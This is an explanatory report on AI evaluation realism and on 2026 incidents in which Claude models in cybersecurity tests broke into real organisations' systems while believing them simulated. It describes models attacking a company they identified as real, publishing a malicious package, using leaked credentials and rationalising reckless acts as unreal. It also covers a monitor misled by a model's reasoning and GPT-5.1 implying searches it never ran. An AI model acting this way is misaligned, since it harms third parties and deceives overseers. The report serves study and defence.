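In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method for testing a new model on past ChatGPT conversations. They remove identifying details and the final reply, then have the new model write that reply instead. Everything the model reads comes from real use, so there is no invented scenario for it to detect. Models were about as likely to mistake these conversations for tests as they were ordinary traffic, and much less likely to identify them as tests than conventional tests. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing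 tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

The method works best for a single reply. Suppose that in the original conversation an agent opened a file, and the new model deletes it instead. The record doesn't show what would have happened next, so the tester has to run real software or have a language model invent the result. Real software may need a copy of the user's files and accounts, which raises privacy problems. An invented result is prone to the errors that GlobeBench measured, which are most common for the kind of action that matters here, one that affects things it doesn't name.

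Making tests more realistic also does not stop agents from mistaking real systems for tests. The more closely tests resemble real work, the less an agent can conclude from surroundings that look real. An agent that has learned that convincing companies and computers are often invented may treat a real one as part of a test, as some agents did in 2026.

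## AI agents that mistook real systems for a simulation, 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The prompt for each test stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. The models did in fact have internet access, and they mostly treated what they found online as part of the exercise.

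According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reported a breach by its own models on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its security tests for such cases two days later. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two victims, neither of which had noticed a break-in.

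All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, supplied the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, some of the machines could reach the internet, and the prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models could therefore reach both simulated and real systems, and nothing marked the boundary between them.

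### How the three models responded

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in an invented company's chat application. In one run it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that. It made the same mistake in three other runs. The model described the site and its 433 users as real in its written reasoning, but still downloaded their email addresses and deleted an account.

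Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run and interrupted it with questions. Opus 4.7 correctly answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but wrongly answered 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to be there. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it always admitted that it had none.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its test environment about a software package that the target's staff would install but that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To register, it needed an email address, and to get an email address, it needed a phone number. It spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number and at one point searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic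 thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the scanners leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay. One action later, it decided that the internet was probably simulated, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and the systems' clocks showed 2026. The certificate authorities and the date were both genuine. When the scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors.

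The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether it was on the real internet. One certificate matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, set in the future. It then assumed some neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. About 600 actions after deciding that the internet was a replica, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

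In July, Anthropic pointed out that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, and that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. Later experiments made that look less likely. When researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred, but if its decisions tend to repeat, it might never have stopped.

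### A fourth incident and a wider search

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added an incident from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. The model then found an outside party's machine, used a password stored there to take control of it, and read one person's private information.

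This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed the machines were part of the exercise, and only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages mentioned that they might belong to someone else.

Anthropic's first search had missed the transcripts that contained this run, so it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, which now included seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

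This is only partly reassuring, because a Claude model did the reviewing, and a model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic tested another Claude-based monitor on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have at least eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and permission to hear confidential information from Anthropic's staff. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers now had the same access to internal systems as employees. METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November concerned the company's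 use of AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation of the hacking incidents is separate. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### How much each clue should count

At the start of a run, a model had good reason to think that anything it found was staged. Suppose that the prompt makes the chance that a system is real 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99. The model then notices something ten times as likely in a real system as in a staged one. This multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. A second clue of the same strength makes them 100 to 99, or about 50 per cent, and a third brings the probability to about 91 per cent. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

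The calculation requires the clues to be independent. Ten pages from one website aren't ten separate clues, because anyone who copied the site would have copied all ten.

A complete replica of the internet would reproduce every clue, so no clue can distinguish it from the real internet, just as no test can rule out a good enough host. The clues therefore don't change how likely the replica is relative to the real internet, and copying the internet for one exercise is far harder than leaving a connection open by mistake. Suppose a model starts by giving an open connection a 1 per cent chance, a full replica 0.01 per cent, and a small closed network the rest. Once it has reached hundreds of working websites, it can rule out the small network, and the real internet is 100 times as likely as the replica.

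Neither of Mythos 5's reasons was good evidence of staging. People keep using a model after the date its training data ends, so on real computers it will encounter later dates and perhaps certificate authorities that were not in that data. A clue is evidence of staging only if it is more likely in a staged system than in a real one, and a real system in 2026 was bound to show the date 2026.

Mythos 5 could interpret such evidence better than it did during the run. Anthropic's researchers showed each tool result from the run, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1 per cent that way, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent. For the internal research model, in the period when it was working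 out whether the internet was real, the share judged to be signs of a real system was 66 per cent without context and 31 per cent during the run.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and didn't show them the prompt. A model that has read the prompt should need more evidence before concluding that a system is real. But the prompt doesn't justify counting signs of a real system as signs of a fake one, which Mythos 5 did repeatedly.

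### Why a small chance can be enough to stop

Whether the model should act also depends on how much harm the action would do if the system were real. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 unit and breaking into a real company does 1,000 units of harm. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the company is real, the expected harm is 10 units, so the model should stop. It should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the company is fake. Opening a public web page does almost no harm, so the model could do that even if it were certain that the page was real.

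In one replay, researchers paused Mythos 5 while it was preparing to publish the package and asked how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. It pointed out that its next step, registering a throwaway account, wasn't harmful in itself. But by the numbers above, even a 1 per cent chance that the target was real was ten times too high to justify the attack it was preparing. When Mythos 5 admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back its plans in 7 per cent.

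In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. It asks Claude to act the same whether or not anyone is testing it, to be careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. The July disclosure applied a similar standard to Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought had gone too far "regardless of what it believed about its environment".

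A model can follow this advice without first determining what is real, by attacking only the machines that the exercise names. Refusing every attack would not work, because the purpose of a capture-the-flag exercise is to attack something.

### Open boundaries, broken boundaries and wrong beliefs

In all four Claude incidents, the models used a connection out of their test environment that nobody had meant to leave open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" the environment.

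OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke out of an isolated test environment in July and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Checking that a test environment is isolated would have prevented the Claude incidents, but an isolated environment also has to be secure enough that the model can't break out.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. The test had no boundary at that point, so none had failed.

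The Claude incidents required two separate failures, an open connection and a model that misjudged what it could attack. If the internal research model had been in a properly sealed environment, it could have misjudged every certificate it saw without harming anyone. An open connection also does little damage if the model recognises what it has reached and stops. Sealing test environments therefore prevents incidents like these, but it can't protect the public from an agent that someone has connected to the internet on purpose.

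### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests rather than in the models' dispositions. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated. It said they had kept to the task and pursued no goals of their own. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still described the cause in much the same way, as false information that the models had believed.

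Some critics accepted that the fault was operational but thought it more serious than Anthropic had suggested. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, had gone undetected for about seven months. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, warned that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint.

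In September, Anthropic criticized its own July view, writing that it should not have used the models' statements about their beliefs to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now attributed the incidents partly to two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness.

One experiment was especially hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, after adding realistic details to the last output it had received. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. If it had gone ahead because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced that share more.

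When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not use that route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So the model responded to whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity for doubts it hadn't expressed. They found weak signs but considered them inconclusive. They disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

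Anthropic's training decisions probably contributed. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable. It now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

The July view still explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic continues to believe that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the July view doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going after writing that its target might be real, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had correctly identified as real.

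### Changes to the tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the end of August it had restarted them, with new rules for itself and for any partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

1. The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
2. Before the real tests, the model tries to break out of the environment under close human supervision.
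3. Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
4. The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
5. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes out of bounds.

The prompts also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a prompt contains that claim and a website then responds, the model has to decide whether the claim is false or the website is fake. An instruction to stay off the internet applies whether or not the website is real.

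However, instructions can become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence in the opening prompt may not be enough without the monitor.

Giving agents a reliable way to give up may also help. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone.

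Anthropic made further changes in October, after finding that models had also misused live websites in other kinds of tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one model that submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Anthropic has cut off the live internet in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its safeguards work, according to iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the company as saying it had dropped some public tests and moved others offline or rebuilt them. New software for detecting such behaviour blocked every case in the report when Anthropic checked it, but new cases will be harder to catch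 than the known ones it was designed for.

Moving tests offline prevents this kind of accident, but it also gives models more practice in simulated environments. Anthropic suspects that training in such environments had already biased its models towards concluding that they were in a simulation whenever they were unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest action on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, which did take place in a sandbox, it gave that as its reason for paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card.

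The same problem affects the tests Anthropic has since built to check whether newer models would repeat the incidents. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show how often they would judge a real company's systems to be simulated.
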